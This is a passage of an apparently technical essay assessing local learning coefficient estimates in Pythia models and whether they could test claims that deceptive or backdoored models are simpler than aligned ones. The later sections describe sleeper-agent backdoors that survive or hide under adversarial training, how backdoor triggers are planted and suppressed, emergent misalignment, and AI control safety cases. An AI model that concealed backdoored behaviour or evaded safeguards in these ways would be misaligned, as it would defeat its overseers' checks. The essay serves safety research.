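Stronger localization keeps the chains inside the region, but Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights to within about 5% of their usual size requires a localization strength of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on where the draws land, and the sampler just adds random noise to the checkpoint. By the earlier formula for a quadratic loss, each direction then contributes about ½ × (nβ/γ) times its curvature, so the estimate is the total curvature multiplied by a number the researcher chose.

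### Whether the compression study has the same problem

Ji and colleagues did not test the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, which included a preconditioned sampler, a localization strength of 300 and an nβ of 30. Two rough calculations suggest that the samples drawn with those settings also moved too far.

The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, so an estimate of 100 at an nβ of 30 implies that the sampled networks' loss averaged 3.3 nats more than the checkpoint's. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token is about 1/28 of the checkpoint's. The localization strength also allows large changes to the weights. In a direction where the loss is almost flat, a strength of 300 lets a weight spread by about 1/√300, or 0.058, while the figures from Ji and colleagues imply that a typical weight in Pythia-1B has a magnitude of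 about 0.024.

If the samples are this bad, the estimate might rise during training only because the checkpoint gets better. Suppose random noise ruins the network so thoroughly that its loss is always about 10 nats. The estimate is then nβ times the gap between 10 and the checkpoint's loss, so it grows as training lowers that loss, whatever the shape of the nearby loss landscape.

Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a separate set of runs with an nβ of only 1.77. The whole-model estimates had a correlation of −0.99 with the checkpoint's loss, but most of this pattern came from early training. Assuming a constant loss for the sampled networks explained 86% to 92% of the variation in the estimates over all checkpoints, but only 18% to 49% from step 2,000 onward, where the compression study begins. The checkpoint's loss therefore plausibly explains part of the rise in that study's estimates,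 but probably not all of it.

### Inside the region, the estimate is almost all curvature

Ji and colleagues also computed the estimate using only samples inside the region. They added small random changes to one component at a time, discarded any that left the region, and gave more weight to those with low loss. They used the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, and the curvature there is the Fisher information.

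They could then check how much of the estimate comes from the Fisher information alone. When the changes were 2.5% of the usual weight size, the average loss differed from the quadratic approximation by 0.04%. At 10% the difference was 0.65%, and at 40%, where many of the samples fell outside the region, it was about 10%. Raising the inverse temperature did not make the contribution from beyond curvature much larger. At the highest value they checked in this way, that contribution was typically 0.03% of the estimate.

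The LLC's main advantage over older measures is that it handles directions in which the loss has no curvature but still rises, for example as the fourth power. But at the scale where the predictions stay the same, the LLC estimate adds almost nothing to the Fisher information, which researchers already used to measure how much parameters matter. Pythia could still have directions without curvature. With a change of 0.01, a fourth-power term is 10,000 times smaller than a squared one, so it would barely affect the loss at samples this close to the checkpoint.

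Because curvature explains nearly all of the estimate, Ji and colleagues could calculate its quadratic part for any setting from the distribution of curvatures, without sampling. As nβ/γ grows, the result changes from a multiple of the total curvature to a count of the directions with curvature above γ/(nβ). The count should level off once it includes every direction in which the loss curves upward.

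It did not level off:

| nβ/γ, in units of typical weight size | Growth in the estimate |
|---|---|
| From 10,000 to 100,000 | 3.9 times |
| From 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 4.0 times |
| From 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 | 6.7 times |
| From 10,000,000 to 100,000,000 | 8.4 times |

If a component had 100 directions with a curvature of 1 and no curvature in the rest, the estimate would stay very close to 50 throughout this table. Pythia's curvatures instead shrink gradually to around a billionth, so more directions contribute to the estimate each time nβ/γ increases. The exact LLC exists as a limit, but no setting in this range gives it, and researchers who choose different settings will report very different numbers for the same component.

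### Comparison with what the components do

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the estimates identify the components that matter for a particular task. They chose a task with a known solution. The model reads nested brackets of four types and must predict the next closing bracket, which requires tracking the brackets that are still open. At the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction was correct only 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal.

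They identified the responsible components by intervening on the network, without using LLC estimates. Twenty-six components formed a five-stage circuit, from recognizing each bracket to producing the answer. To check the circuit, they removed the 24 dimensions that encode the open brackets from the outputs of the components that write to those dimensions. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random dimensions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

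They then ablated each component by setting its output to zero, and compared its LLC estimate with how much the predictions changed. The table gives the rank correlations between these two measures at the final checkpoint. A correlation of 1 means both measures put the components in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Bracket strings | Brackets in natural text |
|---|---|---|
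| All 144 components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Attention heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| All components, with equal noise for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The correlation of 0.64 is easy to explain without the LLC. If the predictions are very sensitive to a component, both perturbing its weights and removing it change the predictions a lot. At the settings used here, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the total Fisher information, so they were measuring this sensitivity.

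The exact LLC does not measure how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. For example, a model with one weight w, output s × w and trained value w = 1 has a loss of s²(w − 1)²/2 and an LLC of 1/2 for any positive s. Ablating the weight by setting it to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 100 times larger at s = 10 than at s = 1. A perfect LLC estimator would give the same value in both cases, so a high correlation with ablation effects is not evidence that an estimate is close to the exact LLC.

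The low correlation on natural text may have several causes. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on that kind of text, and they had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. Ablation also tests one specific change to a component, while the estimate averages over random changes to all its weights. The mismatch was just as large when they weakened each component by 1% instead of removing it, so complete removal is not the cause. The last row of the table shows that the result also depends on the noise, which is the same for every weight in that row but scaled to the usual size of the weights in the first two.

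Tracking the components through training gave similar results. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its ablation effect, with a typical correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for factors such as the model's loss. But replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median for all components gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the agreement came from trends across the whole model.

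The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but its typical correlation with the circuit's growth was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components became more influential along directions that the data already constrained. Similarly, raising s in the one-weight example increases the curvature but leaves the count unchanged. A part of a network can therefore become much more important to the network's behavior while an estimate that counts directions barely changes.

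### Tracking compressibility without measuring the LLC

The two studies are compatible, because an estimate can track compressibility closely even if the exact LLC never changes. Suppose a network has 100 weights between −1 and 1, and its loss has the same curvature in every direction. The exact LLC is 50 whatever that curvature is. The table shows what happens as the curvature rises, with γ/(nβ) set to 10, as in the compression study. Its last column gives the bits needed per weight so that rounding the weights raises the loss by at most 0.5 nats.

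| Curvature | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.2 | 50 | 12.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| 32 | 50 | 38.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 45.5 | 5.9 |

A steeper loss needs finer rounding and also increases each direction's contribution to the estimate. A straight line through these five points has an R² of 0.99, about the same as in the Pythia study. The near-linear relation therefore can't show that the estimates follow the exact LLC.

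Curvature may not have risen in Pythia, though. Ji and colleagues found that the total curvature of a typical component fell by a factor of about nine before rising again late in training, while the LLC estimates in the compression study rose steadily. The measurements aren't directly comparable, because Ji and colleagues measured single components on bracket strings and the compression study measured whole models on general text. But they suggest that at least part of the rise in the LLC estimates has another source, such as the checkpoint's falling loss or the shape of the landscape farther from it.

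Two quantities that both rise over training can correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, so comparing their changes between neighboring checkpoints is a stricter test. Ji and colleagues did this with their SGLD estimates and a measure of how well the network represents the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.75 over all of training, 0.60 after they removed the steady trend, and 0.05 for changes between neighboring checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues report no such test for compressibility.

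### What defenders of the estimates can say

One reply is that only relative values matter. Urdshals and colleagues rely on this when they compare checkpoints of a single model, and some evidence supports it. When Ji and colleagues averaged only the later draws of their SGLD chains, the estimates typically almost doubled, but the order of the components barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. In their more careful measurements, doubling or halving the main settings also left the order nearly the same. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that estimates for deep linear networks could rank the networks correctly before the estimates themselves were accurate.

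The order is less stable under larger changes. Switching from noise proportional to each weight to equal noise for all weights reordered the components considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.72 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. Neither choice is obviously right. Even a correct order does not establish the size of the gap between two LLCs, which determines the posterior odds.

Another reply is to treat the estimate as a measurement at a chosen scale and drop the claim that it approximates the exact LLC. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) follows Chen and Murfet's work on language models in describing the inverse temperature β as roughly controlling resolution. It tunes nβ as a single setting, partly because n, the number of examples in the Bayesian theory, doesn't obviously correspond to the number used in ordinary training.

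This is a reasonable way to read the estimates, and a finite scale also matters for a Bayesian learner with a finite dataset. But the scale has to suit the size of the dataset. Watanabe's formula gives an nβ of 30 for a dataset of about 150 examples, and language models train on vastly more, so an estimate at that setting describes the landscape at a very coarse resolution.

The lack of a single value matters less if researchers measure the whole curve. The estimate at each nβ is the rate at which the region's free energy grows with the logarithm of nβ, so the area under the curve gives the free energy, apart from the loss at the checkpoint. This area includes the constant terms that the LLC leaves out. In the example with 100 weights, the exact LLC is the same for the networks with curvatures of 1 and 100. If their losses are equal, the area under the curve shows that the flatter network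 has a lower free energy, by up to 230 nats.

To use this for a comparison, researchers would need accurate samples at every inverse temperature nβ up to the number of training examples. Ji and colleagues tested a slower sampler, which uses exact gradients and corrects its numerical errors, on seven components of Pythia-1B. Many runs failed their checks once nβ reached 100,000.

Sampling around a checkpoint has already proved useful in a large model, which is a more practical defense of the estimates. *Patterning in Practice* applied it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers used susceptibilities to set the weight of each training example, then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

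The retrained model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where the right answer was the longer or more heavily formatted one. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The samples therefore contained information about how training would respond to the data. But susceptibilities are covariances between losses, not LLCs, so this result doesn't show that an LLC estimate from the same samples would be accurate.

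### Cost and scale

In these studies, the largest model with an LLC estimate is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The largest in which researchers sampled from the local posterior is the 9-billion-parameter reward model. The reward-model researchers also used their example weights to retrain a 27-billion-parameter model, but did no new sampling on it.

An estimate for the largest Pythia model takes about three and a half hours on one Nvidia H200 processor and uses about 26 million tokens of text, far fewer than training uses. A developer could easily run dozens of estimates at different settings.

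At the same speed, four chains of 50,000 steps, the most that Lau and colleagues used, would take about 1,750 hours, or 73 days on one processor. Developers of large models could pay for that too, but longer chains alone would not fix the main problem, because in Ji and colleagues' tests at the standard localization strength, the weights had already moved too far after 160 steps.

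## Whether the measurements can check a safety-relevant claim

To test a claim about whether aligned or deceptive models are simpler, one would compare the LLC of an aligned model with that of a model that only pretends to be aligned. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or one for models with planted backdoors or models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers planned to study deceptive alignment with the LLC, but the work went in other directions.

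### What became of the plans

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Standard safety training did not remove it. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that bring out the bad behavior and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior.

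Timaeus' 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, included a project on this result. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that SGD favors simpler modifications, and that narrowing the trigger might be simpler than removing the backdoor. This claim compares the simplicity of two nearby solutions, the kind of comparison for which Murfet expects the theory to be most reliable. Timaeus planned to investigate it with refined LLCs. It also planned a project to detect backdoors with data-refined LLCs, because a backdoored model may compute its answers differently when the inputs change slightly.

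Timaeus asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. In February 2025, it still hoped to demonstrate safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months. But when Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, Timaeus had not built a backdoor detector. The work on deceptive alignment had turned into the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues and into patterning, which means choosing training data to influence which solution a network learns. Timaeus had also worked on using the LLC to tell a model that had memorized a benchmark from one that could really do the tasks. It did not publish this work, partly because other researchers had taken up some of the key ideas.

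Hoogland attributes the missing comparison to limited funding and changed priorities, so its absence isn't evidence that someone tried it and failed. He also reports that someone outside Timaeus detected backdoors with the Bayesian influence function. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes this function, which uses covariances over the local posterior to estimate how training examples affect a model's behavior. The function can help find suspicious examples, but it doesn't show whether the backdoored solution is simpler than a clean one.

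### Related work on reward models

The closest large-scale application is *Patterning in Practice*, the study described earlier that reduced a reward model's bias toward long and heavily formatted answers. Its training data were about 75,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with the better answer. The researchers computed each pair's susceptibilities for the loss on three groups of benchmark questions, in which style pointed to the right answer, pointed to the wrong one or was neutral. They then calculated the smallest overall change in the weights that should shift the three losses in the desired direction:

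new weight of a pair = 1 + α × calculated change for that pair

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. The formula holds only for small changes, but the researchers had to make large ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they swapped the labels for those pairs. They say the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

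The reweighting had a serious side effect on benchmark questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, and so should be answered rather than refused. When the right answer was also the longer or more heavily formatted one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Setting the weights of these pairs back to 1 removed about two-thirds of the drop and preserved the reduction in bias.

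The weights also raised accuracy in other models on questions where style pointed to the wrong answer. The gain was 16.0 percentage points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family, 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, and only 2.8 points in a model from a different family.

These results are useful, but they don't test a simplicity claim, because the biased and corrected models have different losses on the original data. The losses differ because length helps predict the labels. In public preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time. The method also needs a benchmark that reveals the bias. A deceptive model might behave well on any benchmark it recognized as a test, in which case developers would have no loss to use as a target.

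Emergent misalignment may not be a better source of examples. It occurs when a model trained on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tracked this in models that included a 32-billion-parameter one, and found that misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce clearly different solutions. Because more misaligned checkpoints usually had lower loss too, a difference in their LLC could reflect only how far training had gone.

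### How a preference for simplicity can cause misalignment

Simple solutions often generalize well, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a preference for them can also produce a misaligned model, even if the training data specify the right behavior perfectly. In their hypothetical example, developers train a model on a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so that only an aligned model reaches the lowest possible loss. The model might instead learn a shortcut, a simpler rule that agrees with the specifications on most examples.

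The shortcut's lower LLC can outweigh its slightly higher loss until the learner has seen enough data. Suppose the shortcut goes wrong on one training example in 100,000, and each mistake adds 5 nats of loss. Its average loss is then 0.00005 nats higher than the aligned solution's. If its LLC is 500 lower, a Bayesian learner favors the shortcut until it has seen about 190 million examples. Developers could make the examples that expose the shortcut ten times as common. If the LLCs stayed the same, the learner would then switch to the aligned solution after about 17 million examples.

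More data would not correct Hubinger's deceptive model the way it can correct a shortcut, because the deceptive model makes no mistakes in training. For a shortcut, one needs to know the size of the LLC gap to weigh it against the difference in loss. When the losses are equal, it may be enough to know which solution has the lower LLC.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't measure this gap in a language model. They expect aligned behavior to be more complex because human values involve many special cases and subtle distinctions, and they assume that the smaller terms in the free energy formula cancel. Their experimental example is the regression study by Carroll and colleagues, in which the simpler solution was the one that generalized to new rules. The study supports the proposed mechanism, but not the assumption that misaligned solutions are simpler.

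### How to test a simplicity claim

The parentheses study comes closest to a full test and could serve as a template. A complete test would have six steps:

1. Write down the claim before measuring anything. Name the architecture, the training data and the optimizer settings, and say which solution should have the lower LLC.
2. Make several examples of each solution. One way is to add training examples on which the two solutions disagree, and then remove them and keep training on the shared data until the loss stops falling.
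3. Compare the losses of the two solutions on the shared data.
4. Check that the two solutions behave differently on other inputs.
5. Estimate the LLCs over a range of localization strengths and inverse temperatures chosen in advance, and check that the order stays the same.
6. Train many new networks on the shared data from random starting weights, and count how often each solution appears.

In the third step, the losses don't have to match exactly, as long as the difference is too small to outweigh the LLC gap. The posterior depends on the loss on the actual training examples, so researchers can measure this difference without sampling error by running each network once over the training set.

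In the fifth step, the researchers should also report a simpler measure, such as the total curvature of the loss. If curvature predicts the counts as well as the LLC does, the test supports the idea that training favors flat solutions, but it gives no reason to use the LLC.

One correct prediction would be weak evidence, since random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers would need to repeat the test on different tasks. With ten tasks, random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, and all ten right 0.1% of the time. The researchers could start with the grid world in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which would take little compute.

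Researchers could also use the counts to check how closely training follows the posterior odds. Suppose three-quarters of the new networks reach solution A and the rest reach solution B, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or about 1.1 nats. If only the LLC mattered, then at a million examples a gap of 0.08 would produce these odds, and a gap of 10 would make solution B too rare to observe. If researchers measured a gap of 10 and still got a mixture, then either the estimates were wrong, the other terms in the formula nearly canceled the gap, or training did not follow the posterior odds. Networks in the parentheses study reached different solutions from the same data, so researchers should expect mixtures. The LLC might still predict which solution is more common, even if the predicted odds are far too extreme.

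### Why examples can't rule out a simple deceptive solution

Even if the LLC passed this test, researchers could compare only the solutions they had managed to make, but a claim that training disfavors deception covers every deceptive solution the network could represent.

The posterior weight of a class of solutions is the sum of the weights of its members. If their losses are equal, each member has a weight of roughly n^(−LLC) with n training examples, so the one with the lowest LLC dominates the sum once there is enough data. Suppose researchers make ten deceptive models with LLCs between 1,000 and 1,200, and an aligned model with an LLC of 900. If an undiscovered deceptive solution has an LLC of 850, a Bayesian learner with a million examples would favor it over the aligned model by about 10^300 to 1, even though deception looks more complex in the models they measured.

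The LLC of each measured model is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest LLC in its class. The table shows what this means for three claims, assuming equal losses and perfect estimates.

| Claim | Can examples prove it? | Can examples refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some deceptive solution has a lower LLC than this aligned model | Yes | No |
| Every deceptive solution has a higher LLC than this aligned model | No | Yes |
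| The simplest deceptive solution has a lower LLC than the simplest aligned one | No | No |

The claim in the last row is the closest to Hubinger's argument restated in terms of the LLC. It compares the lowest LLCs in two classes of solutions, and someone could always find a simpler solution in either class. The opposite claim, that the simplest aligned solution has the lower LLC, has the same problem.

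Proving that no deceptive solution is simpler would require a lower limit on the LLC that holds for every deceptive solution. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* notes that the LLC of a single solution is at least half the rank of its Hessian, which is the number of independent directions with curvature. But a limit calculated for one solution doesn't apply to solutions that nobody has found. Mathematicians can classify all the perfect solutions of a deep linear network, but not those of a transformer.

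Researchers can still search harder, for example by continuing to train each deceptive model on the shared data with added noise, which might move it to a more degenerate version of the same solution. They could also count how often training produces a deceptive model. If none of 1,000 independent runs does, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Counting works for small networks whose behavior is easy to check, but developers can't train a frontier model 1,000 times, and they might not recognize a deceptive one.

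### How precise the estimates would have to be

Showing that even one particular deceptive model has a lower LLC than an aligned one requires precise estimates. If both models have an LLC of about 100,000 and each estimate is accurate to within 1%, each estimate could be off by about 1,000. An LLC gap of 10 would be enough for a Bayesian learner with a million examples to strongly favor the model with the lower LLC, but that gap is only a hundredth of the uncertainty in each estimate.

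Averaging many estimates would reduce the error, but slowly. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1,000, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 1,400. To reduce this to 5, so that a gap of 10 would be two standard deviations, researchers would need 80,000 estimates for each model. At three and a half hours per estimate, the time needed for the largest Pythia model, this would take 560,000 processor-hours for both models. Computing the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter reward model took about 2,000 processor-hours, on a newer processor.

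A large developer could pay for this, but averaging removes only random errors. If the method overestimated one model's LLC by 0.01% more than the other's, the error would be as large as the gap. In deep linear networks, the method's bias depended on how degenerate the solution was.

Errors that affect both models equally cancel. Researchers could make cancellation more likely by using the same data batches and random noise for both models. If the models differ in only one component, researchers could also estimate that component's refined LLC. A 1% error in a refined LLC of 1,000 is only 10. But refined LLCs don't add up to the LLC of the whole network, so comparing them might not rank the complete solutions correctly.

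Without such improvements, researchers could detect only gaps of several thousand. Even if they found no difference, one solution might still be far more likely than the other.

### Planted and naturally arising deception

The easiest way to get a deceptive model for these tests is to train one on purpose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) explains why such a model may be a poor substitute for a naturally deceptive one. The paper studies attackers who plant a backdoor under certain restrictions, whereas natural deception would have to arise from the architecture and the training data, without an attacker.

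This difference could make an LLC comparison too reassuring. If ordinary training favors low LLCs, an aligned model that it produced probably has a low LLC compared with other aligned models. A planted deceptive model is deceptive because researchers trained it to be, and much simpler deceptive models may exist. The comparison would then make deception look more complex than it needs to be. A fairer comparison would fine-tune one base model toward each solution, using the same method and number of steps.

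The way researchers plant a backdoor can also affect its properties. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports attempts to remove backdoors from several Llama-based models. In two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, training on helpful and harmless answers left the backdoor in place, but a different treatment, called pirate training, stopped the behavior. The post concludes that pirate training seemed to suppress the backdoor rather than remove it. This treatment also mostly worked on one version of an 8-billion-parameter model, but neither treatment worked on another version made with a different training recipe. If resistance to later training varies this much, the LLC may vary too, and one model with a planted backdoor can't represent all deceptive models.

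The choice of data is another problem. Researchers plant a backdoor by training on examples that contain the trigger, and an aligned model has a high loss on those examples. To compare the aligned and backdoored models at equal loss, researchers must leave these examples out. The weights that produce the harmful behavior then affect the loss only if the backdoor activates without the trigger.

For example, suppose a ReLU detects the trigger and its input is −0.5 or lower on all ordinary text. Raising its bias, a constant added to the input, by less than 0.5 doesn't change its output on that text, so the bias adds nothing to the exact LLC. But if the sampler raises the bias by more than 0.5, the backdoor can activate on ordinary text, which raises the loss and the estimate. The estimated LLC could therefore distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one even if their exact LLCs were equal.

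### What a result would add to a safety case

The most favorable result for a developer would be that every aligned model in the test had a clearly lower LLC than every deceptive one. To conclude that training favors aligned models, the developer would still need five premises:

- The estimates are accurate enough to give the right order.
- The deceptive models in the test are as simple as any that training could reach.
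- The losses are close enough to equal.
- The smaller terms in the free energy formula don't reverse the order.
- Real training favors the same solutions as Bayesian learning.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time.

The conclusion would also be about the training process rather than the model the developer wants to deploy. Hoogland says that, at a minimum, interpretability should let us tell a deceptive model from an aligned one. Comparing other models can't do that, because it can only change how likely we think deception is before anyone examines the deployed model.

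Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. They also think a favorable LLC result is 80% likely if the model is aligned and 50% likely if it is deceptive. A favorable result would lower the chance of deception to about 6.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a test with this many weak points can't justify a much larger change. The result could support other evidence in a safety case but not replace it.

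An unfavorable result could matter more than a favorable one. If one deceptive model had the same loss as the aligned model and a clearly lower LLC, the developer could no longer claim in a safety case that deception always requires a more complex solution. The deployed model might still be aligned, but the developer would need another argument for that.

This asymmetry affects who should run the test. A developer who wants a favorable result can get one by not looking hard for simple deceptive models. An outside evaluator could instead try to find the simplest deceptive model, and the safety case could report how much effort went into the search.

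Developers can also write a safety case that doesn't depend on claims about which solution is simpler or which one training prefers. In an approach called AI control, they assume the model may be deceptive and test whether their safeguards would stop it from causing serious harm. This kind of safety case becomes harder to make as models get better at evading the safeguards.
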